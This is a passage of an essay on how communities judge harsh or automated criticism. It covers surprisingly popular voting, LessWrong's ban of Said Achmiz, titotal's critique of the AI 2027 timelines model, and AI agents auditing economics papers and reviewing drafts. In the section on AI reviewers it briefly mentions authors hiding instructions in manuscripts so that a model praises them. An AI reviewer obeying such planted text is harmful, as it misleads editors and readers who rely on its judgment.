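Later tests have been less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied the method to forecasts in three preregistered studies. Among students predicting football games, it was right 51.4% of the time, against 53.9% for the majority. Among the students who did best on a football quiz, it was slightly ahead, at 60.2% against 59.0%. For the 2018 US elections, it beat the majority among people with perfect scores on a political quiz (82.7% against 79.6%) but did worse among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable (71.8% against 77.3%). These gaps amount to only a handful of games or elections, but they suggest that the method needs voters who really know the subject, and that asking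 people whether they do is a poor way to find them.

Lehmann reports another comparison in which the method did not significantly improve on majority voting. Variants may do better. One that takes account of people's confidence, described in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*, outperformed the original on 500 problems. In the most recent test, *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* by Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), 720 online workers ranked items such as films and artworks. Combining votes with predictions gave better rankings than standard voting rules, even where the votes alone were no better than guesses. However, the workers were not specialists, and none of these experiments asked people to judge a criticism of a paper.

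### How the method fails

The method can only bring out knowledge that some of the voters have, so it doesn't help when none of them can see the flaw. Prelec and colleagues claim that it finds the best answer given the available evidence, which may be misleading.

The method also assumes that voters form their opinions independently. Suppose the criticism of the proof is invalid, so 10 of the 100 specialists would normally accept it, but a well-written blog post persuades another 20. If nobody adjusts their predictions for the post, the average prediction is 25.6% but the actual vote is 30%, so the method endorses a false objection. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) designed a different procedure to cope with correlated information and mistaken beliefs about others. A simpler precaution is to collect votes before anyone sees the tally. In the experiments reported in *Studying the "Wisdom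 of Crowds" at Scale*, crowds did worse when people could see the consensus before answering, as users of many rating sites can.

Voters can also cheat by misreporting their predictions. If 20 specialists support an invalid objection and everyone answers honestly, the average prediction is 24.4% and the objection loses. If those 20 all claim to expect no votes for it, the average drops to 17.6% and the objection wins. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such schemes, concludes that nobody should yet rely on them in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse, most participants can't follow the rules, and no scheme fully prevents collusion.

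Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, explain that the original method needs a large group and a question with an objective answer, whereas a paper may have only three reviewers with different tastes. They adapt the method by asking each reviewer to predict another reviewer's verdict. A paper scores well if its ratings beat those predictions. This is meant to cancel the effect of "cheap signals", such as a long proof or a famous author, that sway reviewers without bearing on quality. Politeness could be another such signal. Lu and Kong support the proposal with theory and simulations, and assume that reviewers know how the signals sway their colleagues. With three reviewers and a yes-or-no verdict, their formula leaves unanimously rejected papers at the bottom of the ranking, so it can rescue a paper only if at least one reviewer supports it.

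The time required also limits the method. If 100 specialists each spent 5 hours on an objection, the vote would take 500 hours to find an error worth only 200 hours of their time. Voting makes sense for a few high-stakes disputes, or for questions that specialists can answer from what they already know. An advisory panel could instead require a smaller share of votes for a minority view, but that would help wrong views as much as right ones.

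### What the calculation needs and doesn't have

The base rate is the weakest input. The closest estimate comes from a survey of leading journals by Tom Hardwicke and colleagues, in which 2 of the 58 critiques found (3.4%) led to a correction. But that figure covers only published critiques and depends on authors' willingness to correct their papers, so the base rate among all submitted critiques could be much higher or lower. The survey also provides no hit rate for any screen.

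Studies of tone don't provide a likelihood ratio for politeness either. To estimate one, researchers could collect objections whose validity later became clear and have people who don't know the outcome rate their tone. Rudeness could turn out to predict either invalid or valid objections. Careless people may be both ruder and more often wrong, but some critics are rude because editors ignored them when they were polite, as Jeff Leek suggested of statisticians.

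The civility screen is more useful if politeness tracks validity more closely than in the example. If 40% of noise still passes, the screen does better than reading everything once the hit rate rises above about 71%, because fewer than 2.5% of the rejected objections are then valid. At a hit rate of 80% with only 20% of noise passing, it saves 13,700 hours, nearly as many as the checkability screen.

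Critics can also change the figures by responding to the rule. If half of the 40 people with rude but valid objections rewrote them politely, and nobody else did, the hit rate would reach 80% and the screen would save 11,800 hours, minus the time spent rewriting. But people with invalid objections can remove their insults just as easily, and some are more persistent. As they learn to do this, politeness becomes less informative. AI speeds this up by making criticism easier to write, although it also makes criticism easier to check. Checkable claims are harder to fake, because a script that doesn't work helps the reader reject the objection.

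## How AI safety forums handle harsh critics

Researchers and amateurs argue about AI safety on two websites as much as in journals. LessWrong grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear reasoning, and its users discuss the dangers of advanced AI alongside probability and philosophy. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, many of whose members regard AI as one of the gravest risks. Readers of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, and moderators can ban users. The arguments stay online, so anyone can read the disputed criticism, which is seldom possible with a rejected manuscript.

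### The ban on Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since 2010. He built GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the site, and helped keep Yudkowsky's early essays available. In 2025 the head moderator banned him for three years. Oliver Habryka (2025) wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for about seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

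Achmiz seldom insulted anyone outright. He typically asked an author for a definition or an example, and kept asking if the answer didn't satisfy him. In 2023 another moderator, Raymond Arnold, limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold wrote at the time that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and good, and that the first couple on a post tended to be worthwhile. The long exchanges that followed were the problem, and Achmiz drew more complaints than any other user.

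Habryka thinks forums tend to fail in two ways. In the "sneer attractor", people win approval by mocking others' ideas without saying what is wrong with them, so each reader can imagine a different fault. In the "LinkedIn attractor", members protect one another's reputations by saying nothing bad about anyone. Habryka accepted that Achmiz helped keep LessWrong out of the LinkedIn attractor, but thought Achmiz was pushing it toward the sneer attractor. If LessWrong ended up there, Habryka expected authors to stop posting and the site to die quietly.

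He also argued that a persistent questioner could wear down any author, good or bad, much as attackers take down a website by flooding it with requests. His best guess is that answering a critical comment to readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing it. A critic can also drop out at any point, but an author who goes quiet seems to have conceded.

The ratio is only a guess, and by itself it doesn't show that the questions aren't worth the time they take. Suppose a comment takes the critic 10 minutes and the reply takes the author 50. If 200 people read the reply and it saves each of them two minutes of confusion, the readers gain 400 minutes. If they all understood the post already, the author has wasted 50 minutes. Under the threshold rule for reading objections, with the author's time also counted, the answer depends on how often Achmiz's questions exposed a real gap,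 and Habryka gives no figure for that.

Habryka's other main charge was that Achmiz worded his questions so that they could express either curiosity or an accusation, then denied the accusation when anyone challenged him. In a seminar, people can usually tell which is meant from the speaker's voice. A bare question isn't strictly an objection, because it gives no reason to think the claim is wrong. But Achmiz had written in 2020 that readers should assume an author who ignores simple requests for clarification is ignorant, so authors faced a penalty for not answering his questions.

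To justify a long ban, Habryka borrowed an argument from the economics of crime. If an offense is worth G to the offender and the chance of getting caught is p, a penalty deters only if it exceeds G/p. Deniable insults are hard to prove, so p is small and the penalty has to be large. A commenter objected that moderators are also more likely to convict innocent people of offenses that are hard to prove, and Habryka agreed that he needed to account for this. If p is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 10G. If moderators also mistake 2% of sincere questioners for offenders, each sincere questioner faces an expected penalty of more than 0.2G for asking, and some would decide not to ask.

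### Were the criticisms wrong?

Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, points out in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) that Habryka hardly ever says Achmiz's criticisms were mistaken. One of Habryka's examples comes from a 2018 discussion of Benjamin Hoffman's post about yeast. Hoffman claimed that the post equipped readers to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions as evidence that naive methods give poor results. Habryka listed this among Achmiz's insinuations and did not discuss whether the naive method works.

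Davis is right about that example, but he overstates the general point. Habryka did complain about commenters who confidently assume they know what an author meant, and Arnold reported frequent complaints about nitpicking that missed the point. Misreading an author is also an error, but neither moderator estimated how often Achmiz misread people, and the ban blocked his good comments along with his bad ones.

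Davis replied to the point about effort that checking a claim is usually easier than producing one, so any useful critic will ask questions that take longer to answer than to write, and that readers can vote down the silly ones. Habryka had doubted that votes work this way in long threads, where he suspected only moderators and a few keen users still voted. But he does not look at individual votes, and he admitted that he wasn't sure.

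The two also disagreed about how many authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka claimed that many top authors had named Achmiz as a leading reason they didn't want to post. Duncan Sabien, a prominent author, reported withholding a post because of him, and Elizabeth van Nostrand thought it would be good if he left. Habryka had named Scott Alexander as a discouraged author, but when Davis asked Alexander, he couldn't remember any personal experience of Achmiz. Jacob Falkovich, also on Habryka's list, had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz turned positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that he had discussed Achmiz with both men years earlier, and that he would have imposed the ban even if no prominent author had complained.

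Authors who disliked Achmiz's comments could already block him from their posts, and eight had done so. Davis thought this was enough. Habryka answered that Achmiz publicly criticized authors for using the block, and resumed doing so some months after his 2023 restriction ended. Blocking also can't help a newcomer who has never heard of Achmiz and quits after one bad exchange. Evidence from Wikipedia suggests that newcomers are especially easy to lose this way.

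Users' comments on the ban supported both sides. One former reader said that fear of Achmiz accounted for about an eighth of their decision to drift away, and that they were now more likely to return. Another said he had been useful for spotting bad reasoning and had never annoyed them. A third, whose own criticism several users praised for lacking his sneer, said they were leaving in protest.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor, explained why critics might stay quiet even if nobody bans them. A critic who refutes an average post gets little credit, because people soon forget both. If the critic is wrong, the post stays popular and the embarrassing comment stays visible beneath it. A quick clarifying question therefore makes more sense than a worked-out argument. Wei Dai predicted that discouraging such low-effort criticism would reduce the amount of criticism without improving it. Habryka replied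 that writing posts is thankless too, and that he comments more when he doesn't have to deal with threads like those Achmiz started. Another frequent critic said the ban would hardly change their behavior.

### Who judges the critic

Habryka considered recruiting independent judges but decided against it because, in his experience, committee members have little stake in the outcome and seldom put much effort into a decision. He preferred to take personal responsibility for the decision after a cooling-off period, and to let Achmiz reply under the announcement for two weeks. Habryka was also a party to the dispute. He had once written about 40 comments against Achmiz's style in a single thread over New Year.

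Habryka told users that they are partly responsible for the subtext that many readers find in their comments, and that moderators must sometimes police the "vibe" of a comment without being able to explain it fully. This conflicts with Helen Longino's condition that critics should know the standards by which a community judges them. Habryka tried to reduce the problem by drawing general guidelines from the case, such as a warning against winning arguments by outlasting everyone else.

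Habryka had told users that they could write posts disagreeing with moderators' decisions. When a user, Sting, posted a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away, Habryka took it off the site's public lists and turned it into a comment on the announcement. He said that a series of separate posts would reopen the dispute and take him another hundred hours. Davis objected that a moderator's convenience is no reason to make criticism of moderators harder to find. But Davis's much longer and angrier reply did appear on LessWrong, so the moderators did not suppress the case against them.

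### The critique of the AI 2027 model

Two months before the ban, a much longer and more technical harsh critique had quickly led to concessions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. The group also published a computer model of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined this model.

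One version of the model extrapolates time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The modelers gave about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

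The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. Even AI that could manage only one-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach any threshold by then. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The date depended far more on the choice of curve than on how capable AI was. The infinity itself is not a problem, because the modelers stopped using the curve once it reached their threshold.

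titotal found several other problems:

- The formula for how much AI speeds up AI research implied that progress was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the modelers had estimated 3–30%.
- The write-up fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand.
- A graph that the group had circulated as its prediction did not come from the model.
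- One argument for faster-than-exponential growth, about the shrinking delay before companies release their models, pointed the other way.

titotal made a mistake as well, accusing the group of leaving a parameter out of the write-up when it was in a table, and apologized. Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, had read a draft of the critique for factual errors.

Lifland replied in a comment on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. He awarded titotal $500 under the group's bounty program for finding mistakes and promised to correct the graph in future, drop the faulty argument, and explain that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgment. But he still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. He defended modeling influences that nobody yet has data on and adjusting the results by intuition. He admitted that the exact shape of the curve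 was fairly arbitrary, but still expected doublings to become easier as tasks grow longer, since someone who can complete a one-year project can probably complete a two-year one. He also challenged critics to build something better, which titotal had declined to do.

At first Lifland wrote that the critique would not significantly change the group's median forecast. He later added that it plausibly would, and it did. That December, AI Futures Project acknowledged "a few outright errors" in a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. In one version of the model, with Lifland's settings, fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The main correction prompted by titotal accounted for about nine months of that delay.

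In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. He wrote that readers would have understood that titotal strongly disagreed without it, and that it seemed intended to lower the modelers' status. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word, saying that titotal had already argued with the modelers in private and was now writing for a wider public, many of whom would read only the title. Nobody in the exchange used the tone as a reason not to examine the errors.

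titotal's language was harsher than most of Achmiz's questions. It included "shoddy toy models", for example. But titotal had done most of the work before publishing, so the effort ratio ran the other way. The critique was almost as long as the write-up it attacked, and the modelers could check each claim against their own code. They had also invited corrections and offered to pay for them. These differences probably explain the better reception, but they occurred together, so the case can't show which of them mattered most.

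### A flawed model and its date

AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks the forecasts for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 by January 2026. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over the same nine months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

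By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected faster progress than they had when *AI 2027* appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI.

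An accurate date would not fix the 2025 model, because it would have given much the same answer for a far less capable AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses", including the dispute over faster-than-exponential growth that titotal had taken up. The group's replacement model also missed the speed-up that METR's estimate implied. Three months before November, even its most aggressive version gave that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

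The later dates given in 2025 did not prove titotal right either, since titotal had made no forecast and had criticized only the reasoning. But titotal also advised people not to base life decisions on the model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on LessWrong, praises the investigation but finds titotal too confident about such philosophical conclusions. Someone planning a career needs the best available estimate, even if it is poor, and titotal's advice will look worse if the November forecast proves accurate.

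### Mild and deep criticism in effective altruism

titotal criticized a model that its makers wanted to improve. Some critics of effective altruism say that the movement welcomes this kind of criticism and resists criticism of its basic assumptions or of the people who fund it.

In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of threats to humanity's survival relies on a "techno-utopian approach", a moral outlook that few people outside the field share, and that the field should open its policy recommendations to democratic control. Cremer reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. Colleagues had disagreed about whether to publish it, partly for fear that funders would stop supporting the two of them and their institutions. Such a fear can silence people even if no funder would retaliate.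 But colleagues may also advise against publishing a paper because they think it is weak, and outsiders can't tell how much of the advice was given for that reason.

The following year, the forum's organizers ran a contest for criticism of the movement. They received 341 entries and awarded $120,000. The top winners included a detailed review of the cost-effectiveness model used by the charity evaluator GiveWell and a review of a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Both found fault with particular calculations. Several broader critiques won smaller prizes.

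In January 2023, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs posted *Doing EA Better* anonymously, out of concern for their careers. They argued that the effective altruism movement rewards "shallow" critiques, which suggest adjustments, and neglects "deep" ones about its worldview, its institutions and the power of its donors. Two months earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed. Its founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The collapse made one deep criticism look well founded, because Cremer had asked the movement to diversify its funding a year before.

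Scott Alexander had already argued nearly the opposite in a 2022 essay prompted by the contest. In his view, professions enjoy sweeping criticism of their paradigm because it doesn't commit anyone to act, but resist claims that a particular practice is wrong. On this view, the contest's top prizes count in the movement's favor, since they went to critics who called for definite changes.

Much of the disagreement may arise because some criticisms are easier to check than others. Anyone can check a number in GiveWell's spreadsheet, but no similar test can show that donors have too much influence. Even a fair community would therefore accept small criticisms more often than large ones. To show bias, a critic would need cases in which the movement rejected a deep criticism despite evidence as strong as it accepts elsewhere. The warning about concentrated funding may be such a case, because the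 donors' shares of the money were easy to count.

### How LessWrong screens newcomers

Achmiz got years of argument and a long explanation before his ban, but newcomers to LessWrong get much less. Moderators review a new user's first posts and comments and often reject them with a stock reason. Under a March 2025 policy, authors should not submit chatbot text they have barely edited, and those who write with AI help should spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

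This partly screens people by their standing, since established users can post without review. It is much less controversial than the ban. Davis accepts it and notes that no established user has written a manifesto on behalf of the rejected posts. But established users aren't harmed by wrongful rejections and have little reason to look for them. LessWrong has published a list of rejected posts, so an outside researcher could read a random sample and estimate how many contained a valid objection or a sound argument.

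### Testing whether the ban reduced valid criticism

Davis searched LessWrong's records through a public data interface, which others could also use to compare criticism before and after the ban. Raters who don't know the date or the commenter's name would have to judge whether each critical comment in a random sample of threads exposed a real error, missing evidence or an undefined term. Counting comments would not be enough, because the ban was meant to remove some.

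Suppose that before the ban Achmiz supplied a valid criticisms per 100 posts and everyone else supplied b, and that afterward everyone else supplied b′. The ban reduced valid criticism if

b′ < a + b.

Habryka's argument implies that b′ will rise as discouraged people return, while Wei Dai's implies that it will fall. Researchers would also need to account for other changes on the site, such as the large increase in AI-written submissions. They could subtract the change in b′ over the same period on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same users and topics, although some critics may have moved there.

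Simply comparing yearly totals would probably not reveal the effect of banning one commenter. If raters found 300 valid criticisms on 1,000 posts in the year before the ban, the next year's count would typically differ by about 24 (√600) through chance alone. Only a change of about 50, or one-sixth, would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Researchers could learn more from the places where Achmiz had been most active. They could compare authors he often questioned with similar authors he ignored, and check whether authors who had complained about him now post more. The eight authors who blocked him provide a small earlier experiment, since he could no longer comment on their posts but still commented elsewhere. His three-month restriction in 2023 provides another. If he comes back when the ban ends in 2028, researchers will be able to see whether any change reverses.

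## When AI agents write the criticism

An AI agent is a program that can run code and look things up without a person directing each step. Agents can now download a paper's data, recompute its results and write a courteous report on any that don't match. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests that one graduate student may now be able to complete in a summer a large replication project that used to take years.

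*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well AI models find errors in studies of economic policy, and at what price. The first "reasoning" models caught about 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, in July 2026, a model caught 99% of the errors in papers that contained only one error each. The lowest price of catching half of the errors had fallen about 90-fold in a year.

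Models are less dependable when an error takes unusual insight to see. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, tested several of them on four published economic theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model found a true error without substantial human guidance, although the best one sometimes built counterexamples and corrected proofs. Newer models may do better, but Toda's result suggests that AI so far helps more with checking a suspected flaw than with identifying which flaw to suspect.

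Until recently, a long and detailed objection was a rough sign of a serious critic, since few people would spend weeks on a reanalysis just to be a nuisance. *All Models Are Wrong, But Some Are Trending* argues that the effort research takes filters both its volume and its quality, so when the work gets easier, it becomes harder to judge what deserves attention. LessWrong's rule that authors spend a minute on every 50 words written with AI help is meant to restore that effort, but readers can't see how long anyone spent. Tone is also a weaker cue, because an agent writes politely whether or not it has found anything, and a rude critic can have a model clean up the draft, much as software advised ICLR's reviewers in 2025.

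### An audit of two economists

Supporters of wealth taxes often rely on estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who study inequality and tax avoidance at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2026 an anonymous author published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a website that reports an AI audit of 138 papers.

Two agents, one running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper without seeing each other's work. They recomputed the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. They also checked that cited works supported the claims and examined the assumptions behind the conclusions. Another agent, the adjudicator, then tried to refute every reported problem, dropped the ones it refuted, and looked for problems that both auditors had missed.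 It graded a problem "major" if it materially changed a core number, "moderate" if it affected secondary results or modestly changed a core result, and "minor" if it was a slip in presentation or arithmetic.

The site reports 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. It also reports that 69% of the papers have "at least one", which probably means at least one serious problem, since each of the newest papers has 11 or more problems in total.

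Some entries are easy to check. In July 2026 Zucman and Ben Tippet estimated how much Britain would raise from a minimum tax of 2% of wealth a year on households worth more than £100 million. Households would pay only the gap between that 2% and the income tax they already pay. According to the audit, the paper assumes that all these households pay income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth, while a study it cites gives 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion. A household with £500 million would owe £9 million under the first assumption and £4 million under the second. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) gives the total revenue as £10.41 billion in the paper and about £8.01 billion in the audit. Readers can check the 0.2% and 1.2% figures in the two studies.

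Other entries concern choices on which economists disagree. One paper assigns all of the corporate tax to shareholders, while government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. According to the audit, the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points since 1950 under the agencies' rules, not 13. That may be a useful caution, but departing from the government's convention isn't a mistake.

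### Problems found and errors made

The 99% hit rate that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report doesn't measure how many of an agent's findings are false, because an agent could catch every error by flagging every sentence.

Suppose, using invented figures, a paper makes 100 claims, of which three are wrong. An auditing agent catches all three but also flags 10% of the 97 sound claims, so it reports about 13 problems, and fewer than a quarter of them are real. If an adjudicator then removes 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real errors, 58% of the remaining problems are real. If the adjudicator shares the auditor's misunderstandings and removes only 20% of the false alarms, along with the same share of real errors, about 26% are real. The Saez and Zucman audit averages about 15 problems per paper, but nobody has published the rates needed to tell which case it resembles. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott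 found that models' stated confidence was too unreliable to decide which findings a person needs to check.

The day after the audit began to attract attention, EconoTimes noted that the site cited no independent review of its findings. The closest thing to one comes from astrophysics, where a similar project announced in November 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in the field's papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that the project had announced an audit of 50,000 papers but examined only 659 in detail. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, checked a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first on the list concerned a statement that simulations agree with observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and he found that the agent's proposed correction relied on a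 single calibration that specialists generally avoid. He had coauthored a paper criticizing that same claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it. A few checks can't establish an error rate for 872 findings, but they show that a "major error" on such a list may be an arguable sentence.

The audit also lacks a comparison group, though *The Economist* and Refine, a company that verifies research, supplied a rough one a few weeks later. Cowen (2026) quotes the results in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Refine randomly selected 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person looked over the serious findings. The reviews flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and found at least one grave error in one out of ten papers. If both projects measured errors in the same way, Saez and Zucman would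 make about a third as many mistakes as their colleagues but be about seven times as likely to make a serious one. More likely, the two projects used different standards to separate quibbles from grave errors.

The site's most damaging figure is that 97% of the major and moderate problems with a clear direction make the papers' claims too strong (703 of 722, by its own table). This could reflect political bias, but researchers of any persuasion are more likely to publish strong results, and an agent told to test what a conclusion rests on will mostly find things that weaken it. To tell bias from these effects, someone would have to run the same audit on papers by economists who conclude that inequality has hardly risen.

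### Cowen's endorsement and Zucman's reply

Tyler Cowen (2026), an economist with a widely read blog, linked to the audit on October 28, shortly before the US midterm elections. He called it "extensive and thorough" and wrote that the work and the associated policy arguments needed "a radical revaluation", but did not say whether he had checked any of the findings. Elon Musk spread the post on X.

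Zucman answered the next day that researchers had scrutinized the work for years, that the code and data were public and that "This is how science operates." According to Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, Zucman also described Cowen's promotion of the audit as a hit job, called Cowen a "merchant of doubt" and brought up his connection to the investor Peter Thiel. The phrase "merchant of doubt" recalls Oreskes and Conway's book, but one blog post doesn't amount to the pattern of denial they described. The label also has no bearing on whether rich Britons pay 0.2% or 1.2% of their wealth in income tax. Zucman's appeal to other researchers' scrutiny doesn't settle that question either, because the British paper was a discussion draft that had not yet been peer reviewed.

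The entries on recent papers are civil, and several concede that a paper's main point probably holds, so a civility norm would not have excluded them. Zucman still had reason to feel attacked, because an unnamed person had singled out two economists and a famous person had endorsed the result to a large audience. Answering every objection was also infeasible. At the five hours per objection assumed in the earlier screening example, the 2,035 problems would take about five people a year, and the 147 serious ones would take one person about four months.

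Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, complains that the anonymous author shared no code or data, so nobody could check the audit. The site holds others to a stricter standard, since one of the "moderate" problems it lists is that the agents could not rebuild a paper's numbers from the public files. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication, told his readers that the missing code "is enough to ignore the exercise".

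The missing code is a good reason to ignore the totals and any finding that depends on a calculation nobody else can see, but not to ignore every objection. The objection about the British tax depends on two published studies and some arithmetic. If it is valid, ignoring it because the other 2,034 came without code would be a false rejection.

### Criticism that others can rerun

Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a similar check across economics. Many economics journals require authors to publish a replication package containing the data and code behind an article. Schwartz and colleagues took every package they could get from five leading journals, 4,452 in all, and had an AI system rerun the calculations. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of the articles (78%), counting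 their appendices.

Here too, a flag isn't a confirmed error, since it can come from a typo in an appendix, a missing file or the system's own misunderstanding. Schwartz and colleagues keep correcting the system as they learn from individual cases. In another study that the *Economist* article describes, Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. The AI's work and the original work accounted for about equal shares of the discrepancies, though with better models a larger share came from the original work.

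Schwartz and colleagues also tested how fragile the results were. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data, such as one person or one country, more than doubled a reported estimate or reversed its sign. That estimate was not necessarily the article's main one.

This project differs from the audit mainly in how others can respond to it. The paper names its authors, discloses that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, and covers every available article instead of two people's. It describes the system as open source, although the system had not yet been released when the paper came out in September 2026. An author who doubts a flag can already rerun the same public package. The system also suggests improvements. It made calculations more than ten times faster in 496 articles and developed an extension of the original analysis in 923. Critics who have to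 offer a remedy before anyone will listen could now get one from a machine, so the demand burdens them less than it used to, and others can infer less about a critic who meets it.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted to the 2026 ICML conference. They produced 6,816 logbooks that others could inspect. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Many of the rest were inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too small.

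Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. If only one team had audited each paper, it would have reported its result as a finding. Reviewers later disproved some of the claimed falsifications and confirmed others, including a flawed theorem and a method whose code did not match its mathematics. Some of the authors the organizers contacted began making corrections, which is the last of the five steps between noticing an error and changing the record. The quarrel over Saez and Zucman had not visibly reached that step by mid-November, when Kelkar wrote that it had achieved nothing.

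### AI as the reviewer

Journals can also use agents to criticize papers before publication. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 124 draft papers that scholars had submitted to a Harvard service for early feedback. The service paid experts well for their reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews' quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and once with a specially written prompt and web access.

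A model from another company, GPT-5.5, judged the paired reviews without being told which was which, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims roughly a third as often as the human reviews. Because AI judges may prefer AI prose, King and Worthington also ran the comparison with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

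King and Worthington suggest that AI reviewing could reduce adversarial exchanges between authors and reviewers. This is plausible because a model has no rival paper to protect and doesn't get tired and stop reading at the first fatal flaw. But the guidelines asked reviewers to be constructive and help the author revise, and told them not to judge whether the paper met a journal's standard. The experiment therefore compared how well reviewers helped authors. It didn't test which reviewers would tell an author that a paper was beyond repair, or measure whether either kind of review led to better papers.

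Earlier research that they cite found that AI reviewers could be too lenient, failed to recognize novelty and were open to manipulation. An author might hide an instruction in the manuscript for the model to praise it. Brodeur and colleagues found that teams led by earlier AI models reproduced only 37% of the results they were given, far fewer than human teams, and that people who worked with AI help tended to detect fewer major errors. The 37% figure is out of date, but people's tendency to check less when a machine is also checking may persist.

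AI reviewers' weakness at judging novelty matters most for minority views. An author whose unusual paper is rejected can now hope for more receptive reviewers at the next journal. If most journals used the same two or three models, that author would get similar reviews everywhere. King and Worthington say they did not study the collective consequences of a switch to AI.

### Asking critics to show their work

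Kelkar expects AI criticism to help science if people use it cooperatively, and to produce endless papers and rebuttals if they use it as a weapon. Editors can't easily see a critic's intentions, but they can more easily check whether the critic's work can be rerun. For each alleged error, the critic would identify the claim and supply the data, code or argument that shows it is wrong.

Critics who used an agent already have the code, so they can publish it with little effort, and they need no university post, reputation or even name to do so. The Saez and Zucman audit could have appeared anonymously with its scripts. A rule requiring critics to publish their code would be harder to meet for those examining work that uses confidential data, such as individual tax records, unless someone with access agreed to run the code.

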